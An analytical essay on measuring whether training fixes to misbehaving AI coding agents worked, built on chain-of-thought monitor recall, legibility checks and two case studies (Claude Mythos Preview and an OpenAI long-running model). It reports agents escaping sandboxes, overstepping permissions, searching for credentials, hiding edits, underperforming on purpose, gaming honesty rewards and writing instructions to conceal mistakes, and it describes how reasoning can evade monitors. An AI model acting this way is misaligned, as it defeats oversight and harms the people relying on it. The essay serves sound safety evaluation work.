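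A monitor that read the prompt and the reasoning, but not the answer, flagged only 18% of these cases. Some answers reached three times the word limit even though the models had reasoned about staying within it. The models mostly kept reasoning about the prompt's instructions while training changed their answers. This happened without any penalty on the reasoning, and it didn't require the models to plan to deceive anyone.

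A monitor that saw the answers could have caught the long ones by counting words, so this result doesn't mean that 82% of such cases would escape a real pipeline. But it does suggest how a poorly specified fix could fail. If a developer rewards the agent for avoiding a list of known link shorteners, the agent might learn to use a redirect service that isn't on the list, while still writing about respecting the block in its reasoning.

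Rewards for honesty can go wrong in a similar way. In February 2026, Anthropic rolled back three days of Mythos Preview's training, partly because the model was adding excessive disclaimers to game a reward meant to encourage honesty. A monitor could easily misclassify such disclaimers as honesty.

A model's reasoning can also become harder to read more gradually. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) points out that if people see the reasoning when they rate a model's answers, their preferences can shape the reward used in later training, even if that training never scores the reasoning. The paper also warns that using reasoning monitors to find and patch flaws in training environments could, over many training runs, favour models whose reasoning doesn't reveal the flaws they exploit. This is the same selection effect as in the earlier example of repeated fixes.

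### Reward code that saw the reasoning by accident

OpenAI and Anthropic try to avoid grading their models' reasoning, but both have done it by accident. Anthropic disclosed in its April report that a technical error had given reward code access to the chain of thought in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement-learning episodes. This code sometimes included preference models, which score responses by how much people are likely to prefer them. The affected episodes involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office tasks, and a small set of STEM environments.

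Anthropic doesn't know whether the error significantly affected the model's reasoning, but thinks it could plausibly have had some effect on the model's ability to reason opaquely or keep secrets. Coding isn't on the list of affected areas, which is mildly reassuring for monitoring coding agents. But Zhou and Tao cite a study by Mitrani Hadida and colleagues (2026) in which training on outputs alone made reasoning less open and the effect spread to other tasks, so any effect of the error may extend beyond the listed areas.

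The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, so Mythos Preview's immediate predecessor can't serve as a comparison model trained without the error. The error also seems unlikely to fully explain why Mythos Preview sometimes left its side task out of its reasoning on SHADE-Arena, because Opus 4.6 had the same kind of exposure and still mentioned the side task nearly every time. However, Anthropic gives no figure for how much of the older models' training was affected, so the models may have had different amounts of exposure.

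In August, Anthropic said it had traced the accidental training on reasoning to several misconfigurations in the software behind its training environments. This was one reason for the month-long freeze in April, which the company used to overhaul the software. Rewards and environments now have to follow an agreed specification, and Anthropic added technical safeguards against exposing reasoning to reward code. It also rebuilt its review process and required every repaired environment to pass a new certification before returning to training.

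The rebuild was a sensible response, but it makes flag counts harder to interpret. During the freeze, Anthropic also repaired environments that had rewarded cheating. A model trained afterwards might therefore misbehave less and write more openly about the misbehaviour that remains. The monitor would then catch a larger share of that misbehaviour, which could hide much of the improvement in the flag counts.

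OpenAI studied its own accidents in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*. It found no clear loss of monitorability in the affected models, which didn't include GPT-5.5, but said it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. It still expects monitorability to degrade under enough pressure of this kind. Redwood Research's outside review, *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, judged that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the accidents would otherwise have raised about deploying the models.

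### The case of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI had clearer evidence of a loss of monitorability when it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Its *Safety overview* (2026) stated that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to put incriminating information in its chain of thought.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the measurements, which come from an expanded version of the tests OpenAI introduced in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025). In each test, an agent does a task and a monitor then answers a question about what the agent did. OpenAI compared three monitors. The one that read only reasoning did worse on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol at most reasoning lengths, while the one that read only actions and outputs did better on Astra. The one that read everything generally did worse on Astra, so the more revealing actions didn't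 make up for the less revealing reasoning. All three monitors were copies of Sol, which may have interpreted Sol's reasoning more accurately than Astra's.

Astra's reasoning was harder to read mostly because it was shorter. Its chains of thought were more often empty or nearly empty. When OpenAI compared longer chains of thought of equal length, much of the gap between Astra and Sol closed. The gap persisted in a test of destructive actions, one of the tests closest to the incidents that coding agents cause. On impossible coding tasks, Astra's short chains of thought also used milder language than Sol's. Astra often described a workaround as ordinary code organisation, while Sol more openly described bypassing the constraint.

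OpenAI doesn't yet know the cause. It also found that Astra had much more control over its own reasoning, and that this control increased during reinforcement learning. OpenAI is fairly confident that it didn't put significant direct pressure on the reasoning, and quite confident that changes to the model's architecture don't explain the extra control. Astra reportedly uses looped Transformers, which run text through the same layers repeatedly. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that this alarmed them, mainly because other companies might take the technique further until nobody could follow a model's reasoning.

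The loss matters for a comparison in the same system card, in which OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with both models. Its monitor raised 73 serious flags for Sol and 34 for Astra, a drop of 53%. OpenAI says it determined misalignment in this comparison by judging the chain of thought, the part of the transcript that had become less informative.

Lower recall is unlikely to explain the whole drop. If nearly all the flags were correct, recall would have had to fall by more than half to produce the drop without any change in behaviour. Flags for searching for credentials also became more common, which wouldn't happen if the monitor had simply started missing more of every kind of misbehaviour. But a smaller loss of recall could explain part of the drop. If recall had fallen from 90% to 65%, for example, the real reduction would be about 36%. OpenAI doesn't report the monitor's recall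 for either model on these tasks, so nobody outside the company can correct for this.

### What an agent can't easily leave out

There is good reason to expect some evidence to survive, because models still do much better on hard problems when they can write out their reasoning. Anthropic has little confidence that any frontier model gives a complete account of how it reasons, but it argues that a model's thinking about anything it leaves out is less sophisticated than it could be with writing. A model can do some useful computation while it writes unrelated text, but Anthropic considers this much weaker than reasoning step by step.

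OpenAI tested the idea by giving agents a software task along with a secret maths problem that Astra needed between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve. Astra could solve these problems alongside the main task, but a monitor with access to everything always detected this. A sabotage plan that needs that much thought should leave similar evidence.

How much protection this gives depends on how hard the misbehaviour is, and models can do more and more without writing down their reasoning. The UK's AISI measured this with competition maths problems, rating their difficulty by how long they would take a person. Without written reasoning, Astra solved half of the problems that would take a person 30.9 minutes, while Sol solved half of those that would take 3.6 minutes. AISI cautions that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its result.

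The argument is weakest for everyday habits, because they require almost no thought. An agent that knows about link shorteners can make a short link without planning it, and a fix usually targets habits of that kind. In one exercise, OpenAI told Astra to attack a planted target and mentioned that a monitor was reading its reasoning. Some of the successful attacks contained no written reasoning. A monitor that could also see the actions caught every attack, because the actions were blatant. But making a short link looks harmless, so a monitor needs the reasoning to detect the problem.

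A model might also write its reasoning in a form that people can't read, for example by hiding information in its choice of words or punctuation. Anthropic looked for this in Mythos Preview with a paraphrase test:

1. It took 9,000 maths transcripts from the model's training, each with its written reasoning.
2. Claude Sonnet 4 paraphrased the reasoning, which should keep the plain meaning and erase most hidden codes.
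3. Anthropic trained one copy of the base model on the original reasoning and another on the paraphrases.
4. It compared the two copies on an internal maths benchmark.

The copies performed about equally well. If the original wording had carried useful hidden information, the copy trained on paraphrases should have done worse. This is good evidence that the model's maths reasoning means roughly what it appears to mean. But the transcripts included no tool use and came from an earlier version of the model, so the result may not apply to long coding sessions. The test also can't detect omissions. If an agent never wrote down why it made a short link, the paraphrase won't contain the reason either. Anthropic says the result doesn't show that the model always writes down what a monitor needs.

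An ablation test, which removes evidence on purpose, addresses the problem of omission more directly. Anthropic took SHADE-Arena conversations, deleted the agent's direct discussion of its secret side goal, and gave its completion-only monitor the remaining reasoning. The monitor still flagged 97% of the conversations. (The 97% mentioned earlier came from another monitor, on transcripts with nothing removed.) It seems that a monitor can detect a side task from details in the agent's reasoning, even when the agent never names the goal.

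This result is encouraging, but training can change an agent's reasoning more than deleting sentences does. The agent could discuss the goal freely when it wrote the remaining text, so that text may still contain traces that training would also remove. The monitor had several chances to raise a flag in each conversation. Anthropic doesn't report how many conversations there were or how often the monitor flagged harmless ones edited in the same way. The behaviour was sabotage, which tends to look stranger than a short link. Mythos Preview also sometimes escaped detection when it left the side task out of its own reasoning.

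### Comparing a reasoning monitor with an action monitor

A company can look for signs that a fix has made the agent's reasoning less informative by running two frozen monitors on the same traffic, one that reads only the reasoning and one that reads only the actions. If it has, the reasoning monitor's count of incidents should fall by more than the action monitor's. If the fix reduces incidents, both counts should fall together.

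Suppose 200 incidents occur in the period before a fix. The reasoning monitor catches 90% of them and the action monitor catches 60%. The table shows how many incidents reviewers would confirm from each monitor's flags in five cases, ignoring chance variation.

| What the fix did | Incidents, before and after | Reasoning monitor | Action monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Nothing, but reasoning recall fell to 65% | 200 and 200 | 180 and 130 | 120 and 120 |
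| B. Halved the incidents | 200 and 100 | 180 and 90 | 120 and 60 |
| C. Halved the incidents, and reasoning recall fell to 65% | 200 and 100 | 180 and 65 | 120 and 60 |
| D. Nothing, but reasoning recall fell to 65% and action recall to 43% | 200 and 200 | 180 and 130 | 120 and 86 |
| E. Removed 50 incidents that only the reasoning revealed | 200 and 150 | 180 and 130 | 120 and 120 |

With only the reasoning monitor, the company in case A would report a 28% improvement, but the action monitor's steady count conflicts with that result. Each count is the number of incidents multiplied by recall, so dividing the reasoning monitor's after-to-before ratio by the action monitor's cancels out the number of incidents. In case A that gives 0.72, which means the reasoning monitor's recall fell by 28% relative to the action monitor's. Case C also gives 0.72, but there the action monitor's count shows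 that incidents halved.

The comparison fails in case D, where the actions have also become subtler. Both counts fall by 28%, as they would after a modest success. It also fails in case E, which produces the same four counts as case A even though the fix removed a quarter of the incidents.

Looking at individual incidents helps to tell case A from case E. The company takes the 120 incidents that the action monitor caught in each period and counts how many the reasoning monitor also flagged. In case A, if the two monitors' errors are independent, the count falls from 108 to 78. In case E, if the reasoning monitor catches everything the action monitor does, the count stays at 120, because the fix removed only incidents that the action monitor had never caught.

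This check needs many incidents. With a tenth as many, the company would be comparing about 11 out of 12 with 8 out of 12, a difference that chance could easily produce. The check might also reveal case D, but not if the incidents with subtle actions are also the ones with sparse reasoning. The action monitor would then catch mostly blatant incidents in which the agent still explains itself, so the overlap would be high even though both monitors missed the other incidents.

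The action monitor's recall can also rise. Astra was easier to judge from its actions than Sol was, and in one test this was because Astra hid stolen figures more conspicuously. Suppose a fix halves the number of incidents from 200 to 100, but the remaining ones are more blatant, so action recall rises from 60% to 80%. The action monitor's count then falls by only a third, from 120 to 80, while the reasoning monitor's count falls by half if its recall is unchanged. The company might wrongly conclude that the agent's reasoning had become less open.

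Reviewers can introduce the same bias as the monitor. If they rely on the agent's reasoning to decide whether a deletion was reckless or a permitted clean-up, they will dismiss more of the action monitor's correct flags once the agent explains less. The action monitor's count will then fall along with the reasoning monitor's, as in case D, even though the action monitor's recall hasn't changed. A written rule that defines an incident by what the agent did and what it had permission to do reduces this risk.

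### Checks to run after a fix

The most useful check is to measure both monitors' recall on new sessions from the fixed agent that are known to contain the misbehavior. For the link-shortening habit, the company would run the fixed agent on tasks with blocked pages and use network logs to find the sessions where it got around a block. Choosing sessions by the agent's reasoning instead would select the ones where it still explains itself. Telling the agent to misbehave is a poor substitute because it may mention the instruction.

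The company needs about 43 known positives from each version of the agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in recall from 90% to 65%. The better the fix works, the more runs it takes to collect them from the fixed agent. If that agent gets around the block in 5% of the test tasks, collecting 43 cases will take about 860 runs. The company can also use these runs to measure directly how often the agent still misbehaves on these tests. Zhou and Tao argue that this kind of behavioural check, independent of the monitor's score, is necessary whenever the monitor was used in training.

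An easier check is to run the old and new agents on the same tasks, with the settings employees normally use, and compare the number of empty chains of thought and their typical length. This would have caught much of what changed in Astra. People should also read a sample of the reasoning, including some from late in long sessions. AISI could generally follow Astra's reasoning but found it compressed, with more unclear phrases. It also had preliminary evidence that the reasoning became less legible in later turns.

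A paraphrase test is worth running if the agent's reasoning has started to look strange or if training may have put pressure on it. Anthropic's version was expensive because it required retraining the model. A company could instead paraphrase the agent's reasoning partway through a task and see whether the agent finishes equally well. A drop in performance would be hard to interpret, though, because the agent might just be reacting to text it didn't write.

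Standard monitorability tests can show whether the problem goes beyond one habit. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues) describes three kinds. An intervention test changes something in the agent's situation, such as adding a hint, and checks whether the monitor can tell that the change affected the result. A process test checks whether the monitor can identify the steps the agent took, and an outcome-property test checks whether it can identify a measurable feature of the output, such as whether the code cheats. OpenAI has released the scoring code and most of the datasets (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*).

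The suite's main score is called g-mean². In its simplest form, it is

g-mean² = recall × (1 − false-positive rate)

A monitor that flags everything has perfect recall but scores zero, because its false-positive rate is 100%. To judge a fix, the company should look at recall and the false-positive rate separately, because monitors that behave very differently can get similar scores. A monitor with 65% recall and a 1% false-positive rate scores 0.64, and one with 90% recall and a 28% false-positive rate scores 0.65. The first misses 35% of the incidents, while the second would produce more false alarms than reviewers could handle.

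The company can also test controllability, which is how well a model follows instructions about its own reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. Astra followed such instructions 60.9% of the time when its chains of thought were about 1,000 tokens long, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. Korbak, Carroll and colleagues at OpenAI treat high controllability as an early warning that a model may become able to hide its reasoning. They caution that a low score doesn't guarantee good monitorability, since direct pressure on the reasoning could still make it harder to monitor. A highly controllable model can also distort the monitorability tests. When OpenAI told Astra to be less monitorable on one test, the monitor's recall fell.

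If these checks show that monitorability has fallen, the company may be able to restore some of it. Yan and Hewitt had a language model infer from training samples what the reward favoured, then added that description to the prompt during training. The trained models began to state the real aim in their reasoning, and monitorability rose by 24 or 42 percentage points on average, depending on the measure. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) describes an additional training stage that strengthens the link between a model's reasoning and its output. This stage recovered most or all of the lost monitorability in three models whose reasoning had been degraded.

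Such a repair brings recall back up. If a fix halves the incidents from 200 to 100 and a later repair restores the monitor's recall from 65% to 90%, the confirmed count goes from 180 before the fix to 65 after it and 90 after the repair. Anyone comparing only the last two counts would think the habit was coming back.

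## Two published fixes checked step by step

Anthropic and OpenAI have each described a case in which staff used a new model, the model misbehaved, the company changed it, and the worst misbehaviour seemed to stop. Neither company claims to have run a controlled comparison. But a reader of either account will probably come away thinking that the fix worked, and eight questions help to decide how much of that the evidence supports:

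1. Coverage: did the monitor read a known and similar share of the traffic before and after the fix?
2. Recall: did the company measure how many incidents of this kind its pipeline catches, for both the old and the new agent?
3. False alarms: did people confirm the flags, or did the company correct for the wrong ones?
4. Unchanged monitor: did the same monitor, filters and reviewing rules apply in both periods?
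5. Comparable traffic: did both agents do similar work, with similar permissions and safeguards?
6. Independent monitor: did the company keep the monitor out of the training and out of the choice between fixes?
7. Legible reasoning: did the company check that the new agent explains itself as openly as the old one?
8. Enough data: were there enough incidents and enough traffic to make chance an unlikely explanation?

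### What Mythos Preview did, and what Anthropic changed

Anthropic first gave its staff an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026 and published its findings on 7 April. In those six weeks, Anthropic saw a few dozen significant incidents in internal use. In one, a researcher asked the model to stop a single evaluation job, and it stopped all similar jobs on the server, including other people's, despite specific warnings to be careful. In another, the model put an employee's code-related material on a public GitHub page against the employee's wishes. On several occasions, it searched the memory of running programs for credentials and got into services that Anthropic had deliberately kept from it.

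A few incidents involved apparent concealment. In one, the model found a way to edit files it had no permission to edit, then made sure the edits wouldn't appear in the project's change history. In another, it found the exact answer to an estimation question using a method the instructions prohibited. It didn't report this, and reasoned that its final answer shouldn't be too accurate.

The first episode on Anthropic's list doesn't belong in a count of live incidents because it happened in a test. A simulated user told the model to escape from a secured computer and send a message to the researcher. The model did both, then posted details of its exploit on several obscure public websites, which nobody had asked it to do. That is worrying, but since the test included a request to escape, we would learn nothing from the episode's absence in later live traffic.

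In response, Anthropic added several reinforcement-learning environments that tempt the model to raise its own privileges, use destructive cleanups or workarounds, or do more than the task warrants. The model loses reward if it does any of these. In some variants, the transcript already contains the misbehaviour when the model takes over, and training teaches it to admit what went wrong and avoid making things worse.

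The new environments don't reward the model for finishing the task. If they did, the model could get the most reward by finishing with a workaround that the grader didn't notice, so the training might teach concealment. Without that reward, the model could learn to give up, but a test in which another model simulated a production system suggests that this didn't happen. The final version took destructive actions in 0.3% of runs and was ineffective in another 0.5%, for example because it abandoned the task too early. The most common staff complaint about the final version was that it kept going when an obstacle should have made it wait for a person. This also suggests that the model didn't learn to give up, and that a milder form of the original habit remained.

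These environments were one of several changes. Anthropic also adjusted the training at several points with the incidents in mind, and was separately addressing errors in its older environments, which it thinks may also have contributed to the behaviour. So even a perfect before-and-after comparison would measure the combined effect of these changes.

### Checking the Mythos Preview evidence

Anthropic reports that all the severe incidents, and nearly all the significant ones, came from earlier versions of the model. People judged these cases, so false alarms are a minor problem for this count. Limited reviewing time probably didn't hide a change either, because at about 50 trajectories a week, researchers would have read roughly 300 in six weeks, far more than the few dozen significant incidents.

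Missed incidents are a bigger problem. The monitor flagged five of seven real transcripts of roughly this kind, but seven is too few to estimate its recall well. The filter after it also dropped two mass deletions of cluster jobs, although destructive clean-up is one of the habits the fix targets. Anthropic doesn't report recall separately for early and final versions of the model, or say whether the monitors covered the same share of traffic from each.

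Anthropic replaced the monitor during the deployment. The replacement did better on most tests and flagged more traffic, so it should have made later incidents easier to find. That would bias a before-and-after comparison against the fix, so the change of monitor is unlikely to explain why severe incidents disappeared. The effect of the filters is harder to judge, because Anthropic updated them regularly without measuring how the updates affected recall.

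The traffic also changed, in ways that could have raised or lowered the number of incidents. Staff came to use the model more broadly and gave it more access and less supervision than earlier models, which should have produced more incidents. But Anthropic added controls on network traffic after some confidential material reached public pages, and employees who had heard about the early incidents may have been more careful about what they let the model do. Nobody outside the company can tell which effects were larger.

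Anthropic kept its measurement more independent of its fix. It says it didn't train against its deployment monitors, and that it developed the new environments without testing successive versions against any evaluation. It also avoided imitating the internal settings where the incidents occurred, so an improvement in those settings would be evidence that the training generalized. The monitor influenced the fix only by revealing some of the problems. A smaller concern is that the monitor and the agent are both Claude models and may share blind spots.

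The training may have changed how openly the model writes. Teaching a model to admit mistakes should make its remaining incidents easier to spot, so a monitor would understate the improvement. But some training in other areas accidentally exposed the model's reasoning to reward code, which could have made that reasoning less open. Anthropic's study of the model's internal activity found signs of concealment during some early cover-ups, even where the written reasoning was ambiguous. A monitor that reads only text could miss such cases. Anthropic doesn't report a comparison of how openly the early and final versions explained their misbehaviour.

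### What the absence of severe incidents can bear

The strength of the evidence from the absence of incidents depends mostly on how much staff used the final version before Anthropic published its findings. That version was the last of several to appear in those six weeks, so it may have handled only a small part of the work. Anthropic doesn't report that version's share of the traffic.

Suppose there were 36 significant incidents, including two from the final version, and six of the 36 were severe, all from earlier versions. These figures are invented to fit Anthropic's description. The table shows how likely this result would be if the training changes had no effect and every version caused incidents at the same rate.

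| Final version's share of traffic | Significant incidents expected from it | Chance of two or fewer | Chance that none of the six severe ones came from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.8 | 73% | 74% |
| 10% | 3.6 | 29% | 53% |
| 20% | 7.2 | 2% | 26% |
| 40% | 14.4 | Below 0.1% | 5% |

If the final version handled a twentieth of the traffic, this result is what a fix with no effect would produce. If it handled a fifth, the low number of significant incidents is good evidence of an improvement, but the absence of severe ones still isn't. Anthropic worries most about the severe incidents, but there are too few of them to support much of a conclusion on their own.

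The evidence is probably somewhat weaker than it appears in the table, because incidents tend to cluster and reviewers had the least time to find and confirm those from the newest version.

The pipeline's estimates are upper limits on how often each behaviour occurred in the internal traffic it monitored.

| Behaviour | Reported frequency | In the final version? |
|---|---|---|
| Trying to get around restrictions | Below 0.01% of completions | Yes, to a lesser extent |
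| Starting sub-agents with looser permissions than the user probably wanted | Below 0.01% of completions | Yes, to a lesser extent |
| Putting confidential material on pages open to outsiders | Below 0.0002% of completions | Yes, very occasionally |
| Clear dishonesty, such as planting a software flaw and presenting it as a discovery | Below 0.0002% of completions | No clear case |
| Trying to manipulate a model that was judging its work | Fewer than ten cases | No case found |

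The more common behaviours became less frequent, and two of the rare ones disappeared. A real improvement could produce this pattern, but so could a smaller sample, because rare behaviours are the most likely to be missed when there is less traffic to search. The confidential pages and the dishonesty were both under the 0.0002% limit, but the confidential pages still appeared in the final version. This is a hint that the sample was large enough to reveal some very rare behaviour, though the two may not have been equally common.

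Showing that the cover-ups have become rarer would require much more traffic. If they occurred in one transcript per million before the fix, the 3/n formula would require about three million transcripts from the final version with no cover-ups, or more than four million at 70% recall.

Fixed tests avoid some of these problems because every version faces the same situations. Anthropic's automated audit, in which one model investigates another, found less reckless tool use and less deception in the final version than in an earlier one. It also found no cases of the final version doing something destructive without fully disclosing it.

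In a more specific test, outside testers had the model continue research sessions in which an AI had already begun to undermine the work, and counted how often the model kept undermining it. An earlier checkpoint (a version of the model saved partway through training) did so in 12% of cases and a later one in 7%, compared with 3% for Claude Opus 4.6. The difference between 12% and 7% would pass the usual significance test only with about 260 or more cases per checkpoint, and Anthropic doesn't report how many there were. The test also somewhat resembles the new environments that begin with misbehaviour already in the transcript, so the model may have learned to handle that format in particular.

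The early versions looked safer than Opus 4.6 on every assessment that isolated the model's own inclinations, but they then caused the severe incidents. Better scores on similar tests therefore can't establish that such incidents have stopped, though they are still some evidence. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study in which models that scored better on an evaluation tended to do better in production too, even though their behaviour in the two settings differed.

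The fix probably helped. Nearly all the evidence from the live incidents and the tests supports this, and the better monitor and wider use should have made a failed fix easier to see. But the size of the improvement is unknown. Anthropic could estimate it more precisely by running one frozen monitor over stored transcripts from the early and final versions, having people check a sample from each, and publishing the number of transcripts alongside the number of incidents.

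### OpenAI's pause and retraining

OpenAI's case involves an internal model that was trained to work alone for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they reached the limits of their sandbox, but this one often kept trying. Before it opened the public pull request described earlier, it spent an hour looking for a weakness in the sandbox. Earlier models given the same task didn't find one and gave up on that step.

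OpenAI paused internal access after several incidents like this. It then made four changes:

- It built evaluations from the failures it had seen.
- It trained the model to remember instructions better over long runs.
- It added the monitor that reads whole trajectories and can pause a session.
- It gave users better tools for inspecting and controlling long sessions.

It restored limited access and described the episode on 20 July 2026, several weeks after redeployment began.

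Only the retraining was meant to change what the model tries to do, and it may not have dealt with the main cause. The blogger thezvi finds it hard to believe that the model had forgotten it wasn't supposed to escape its sandbox. The incident with the private solutions supports this doubt, because the model wrote openly that it was getting around the scanner, so it evidently knew about the obstacle. The pull request looks more like a memory failure, since the model had two conflicting instructions about where to post its results and followed the wrong one. Better memory might therefore prevent only some incidents. OpenAI gives the memory training as an example, so it may have done other training that it didn't describe.

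OpenAI says that when the model improved on the evaluations built from real incidents, it also behaved more safely in production. This claim is the most important one to check because it concerns the model and not only the monitor. But OpenAI gives no rates from before or after the improvement, and doesn't explain how it separated safer behaviour from better blocking.

### Why the replay is mainly a test of the safeguards

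To test the new monitoring, OpenAI replayed a small set of internal environments in which the model had previously done something misaligned. It reports that the new safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions and that the ones they missed were all low severity. It doesn't say how many environments it replayed, how many misaligned actions the model attempted, or how many the safeguards caught.

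The share of attempts that the safeguards catch doesn't depend on how many attempts there are. Suppose the original runs contained 40 misaligned actions and the old safeguards caught ten, or 25%. In the replay, the new safeguards catch 75%.

| Effect of the retraining | Attempts in the replay | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| Halved the attempts | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Removed 80% of the attempts | 8 | 6 | 2 |

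If OpenAI means that the safeguards caught a larger share, all three rows fit its description equally well. If it means a larger number, the bottom row doesn't fit, because six is fewer than the original ten. If the model had improved as much as possible, the monitor would have had very little to catch. So the published finding is good news about the monitor, and at most it shows that the model still attempted some misaligned actions.

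OpenAI also doesn't specify which model it replayed. It writes that "the model" ran again with the new safeguards in place, which could mean the original or the retrained version. If it was the original, the replay didn't test the retraining. If it was the retrained version, a fall in attempts still wouldn't be enough to show that the retraining worked, because some attempts would disappear from any replay even without retraining.

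OpenAI could have separated the two effects by replaying both versions several times in the same environments, with the monitors recording problems but not pausing the sessions. The difference in attempts between the two versions would then measure the effect of the retraining. To measure the effect of the monitoring changes, OpenAI could have run the old and new monitors over the same transcripts.

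OpenAI built its evaluations from observed failures, then improved the model on those evaluations. If the replay environments came from the same failures, the results show how the system handles problems that OpenAI had already worked on, and are a poor guide to how it handles new ones. OpenAI doesn't say whether it kept any incidents back for the final test.

The low severity of the misses depends partly on luck and on what counts as an incident. OpenAI gives three examples. In the first, the model unnecessarily started a second agent session with its safety checks turned off. In the second, it noticed that a resource had disappeared and began logging into other machines without good reason, including failed attempts on colleagues' machines. In the third, it was stuck and tried to kill every process it had permission to kill, but the command timed out. The last two might have done more harm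 if the failed logins and the kill command had worked. If failed attempts count, all three are incidents of the kind the fix was supposed to reduce.

thezvi concludes that the new system works mostly by catching attempts and preserving instructions, without removing the model's motivation to misbehave. That is a fair reading of what OpenAI chose to measure. As a claim about the model it goes a little too far, because OpenAI hasn't published the number of attempts, and a large fall is as compatible with its account as no fall at all.

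OpenAI later ran a test that isolates the monitors more clearly, because it used a recording in which the agents' behaviour was fixed. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), the company replayed the recorded behaviour from the Hugging Face attack to its current monitors. The monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI ran the test itself, no outside validation has been published, and the company had expanded its monitoring in response to the same attack. The test shows that the monitors would catch a known incident, but it can't show whether later models are less inclined to cause one.

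### What several quiet weeks show

OpenAI says it hasn't observed any serious circumvention of its safeguards since it began to restore access. This describes the model and the safeguards together, so it would be true even if the model tried to escape every day and the monitor paused it every time. It would also be true if the model had escaped and nobody had noticed. As thezvi points out, saying "serious" doesn't rule out lesser circumventions.

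OpenAI later acknowledged that safeguards that block actions limit what it can learn about how models would act without them. For the redeployed model, the number of justified pauses per session would be far more informative than the absence of serious circumventions, and OpenAI should already have that data.

Time is also a poor measure of the amount of evidence. The model's sessions can last for hours, days or even weeks, and only a limited group had access, so several weeks might include a few hundred sessions or a few dozen. Suppose there were 300 sessions and none led to a serious circumvention. If the rate before the pause was one in 50 sessions and nothing had changed, OpenAI would have expected six serious circumventions, and the chance of seeing none would be only about 0.2%. If the old rate was one in 300, that chance would be 37%. OpenAI doesn't give the old rate or the number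 of sessions.

The rest of the checklist doesn't help much. The monitor didn't stay the same, because the fix included a new one and OpenAI kept adjusting it after redeployment. The first version was deliberately conservative, and OpenAI has been tuning it to interrupt users less. That suggests false alarms were common enough to be a nuisance, but OpenAI gives no false-alarm rate. It says the tuning hasn't weakened the safeguards, but a recall test would be needed to support that claim.

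Coverage may also have been incomplete. Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026) reports outside testers' finding that OpenAI's monitors may have missed about 10% of the traffic they should have covered from Codex, its coding agent, between May and July. That period overlaps with the redeployment, though it isn't clear whether this traffic included the long-running model's sessions. A random 10% gap would barely matter, but a gap concentrated in a few unusually long sessions could hide the behaviour that led to the pause.

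The traffic probably differed too. People who regain access to a model after a safety pause are likely to watch it more closely, and the new tools made that easier. OpenAI doesn't report whether users gave it the same kinds of tasks as before.

Finally, the model was candid before the pause, which made its intentions easy to recognise. A monitor that relies on this candour would do worse if the retraining had made the model less forthcoming, and OpenAI doesn't describe any check for this.

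OpenAI found a problem that its tests had missed, stopped using the model, built a monitor that works better on the known failures, and has had no known serious failure in several weeks of limited use. That is a reasonable basis for restoring limited access, but it doesn't show whether the retrained model is less inclined to get around its restrictions.

### A comparison with better numbers

In September 2026, OpenAI published figures for a different behaviour that allow some arithmetic. They accompanied *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which introduced six reports of unexpected behaviour. One of these concerned GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents can write summaries of their work so that a later session can continue it, and some instances of Sol included in theirs instructions to hide mistakes or misconduct. For example, one agent that couldn't find some historical data proposed to invent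 plausible values and tell the user only if asked.

According to Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI*, OpenAI detected such instructions in 2.15% of the monitored summaries from Sol's training and 0.27% of those from GPT-6 Astra's, a fall of 87%. Even if there were only 10,000 independent summaries from each model, the counts would be 215 and 27, so chance is unlikely to explain the drop.

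A loss of recall is unlikely to explain the whole drop either, even though Astra is harder to monitor. Recall would have had to fall by a factor of eight, for instance from 90% to 11%. If it had fallen from 90% to 65%, the real drop would still be 83%. False alarms would probably make the improvement look smaller than it was. If the monitor wrongly flagged 0.2% of harmless summaries from each model, the real drop would be about 96%.

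These numbers are much more persuasive than anything in the other two cases, but they compare two different models rather than evaluate a fix, and Mediafax doesn't mention any specific change that OpenAI made to reduce the behaviour. They also come from training, where the tasks may have differed and a model's behaviour changes as it learns, so the averages depend on which parts of each training run the monitor sampled. The rates are per summary, so if Astra wrote more summaries for each task, its rate per task could have fallen by less. OpenAI cautions that the reports describe individual cases and don't measure how often its models behave this way.

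### The checklist for both fixes

In the table, "not reported" means that the company's account of the fix doesn't include the information, although the company may have it.

| Check | Claude Mythos Preview | OpenAI's long-running model |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Not reported for each version | Not reported |
| Recall | Not met: small tests, not separated by version | Not reported: "considerably more" caught, without counts |
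| False alarms | Met for the significant incidents, which people judged; not reported for the monitoring rates | Not reported |
| Unchanged monitor | Not met: new monitor and changing filters | Not met: the new monitor was part of the fix |
| Comparable traffic | Not met: wider use and new safeguards | Not met: limited access and new safeguards |
| Independent monitor | Met, by Anthropic's account | Not reported |
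| Legible reasoning | Not reported for early and final versions | Not reported |
| Enough data | Not reported: no traffic figures by version | Not reported: no number of sessions, attempts or replays |
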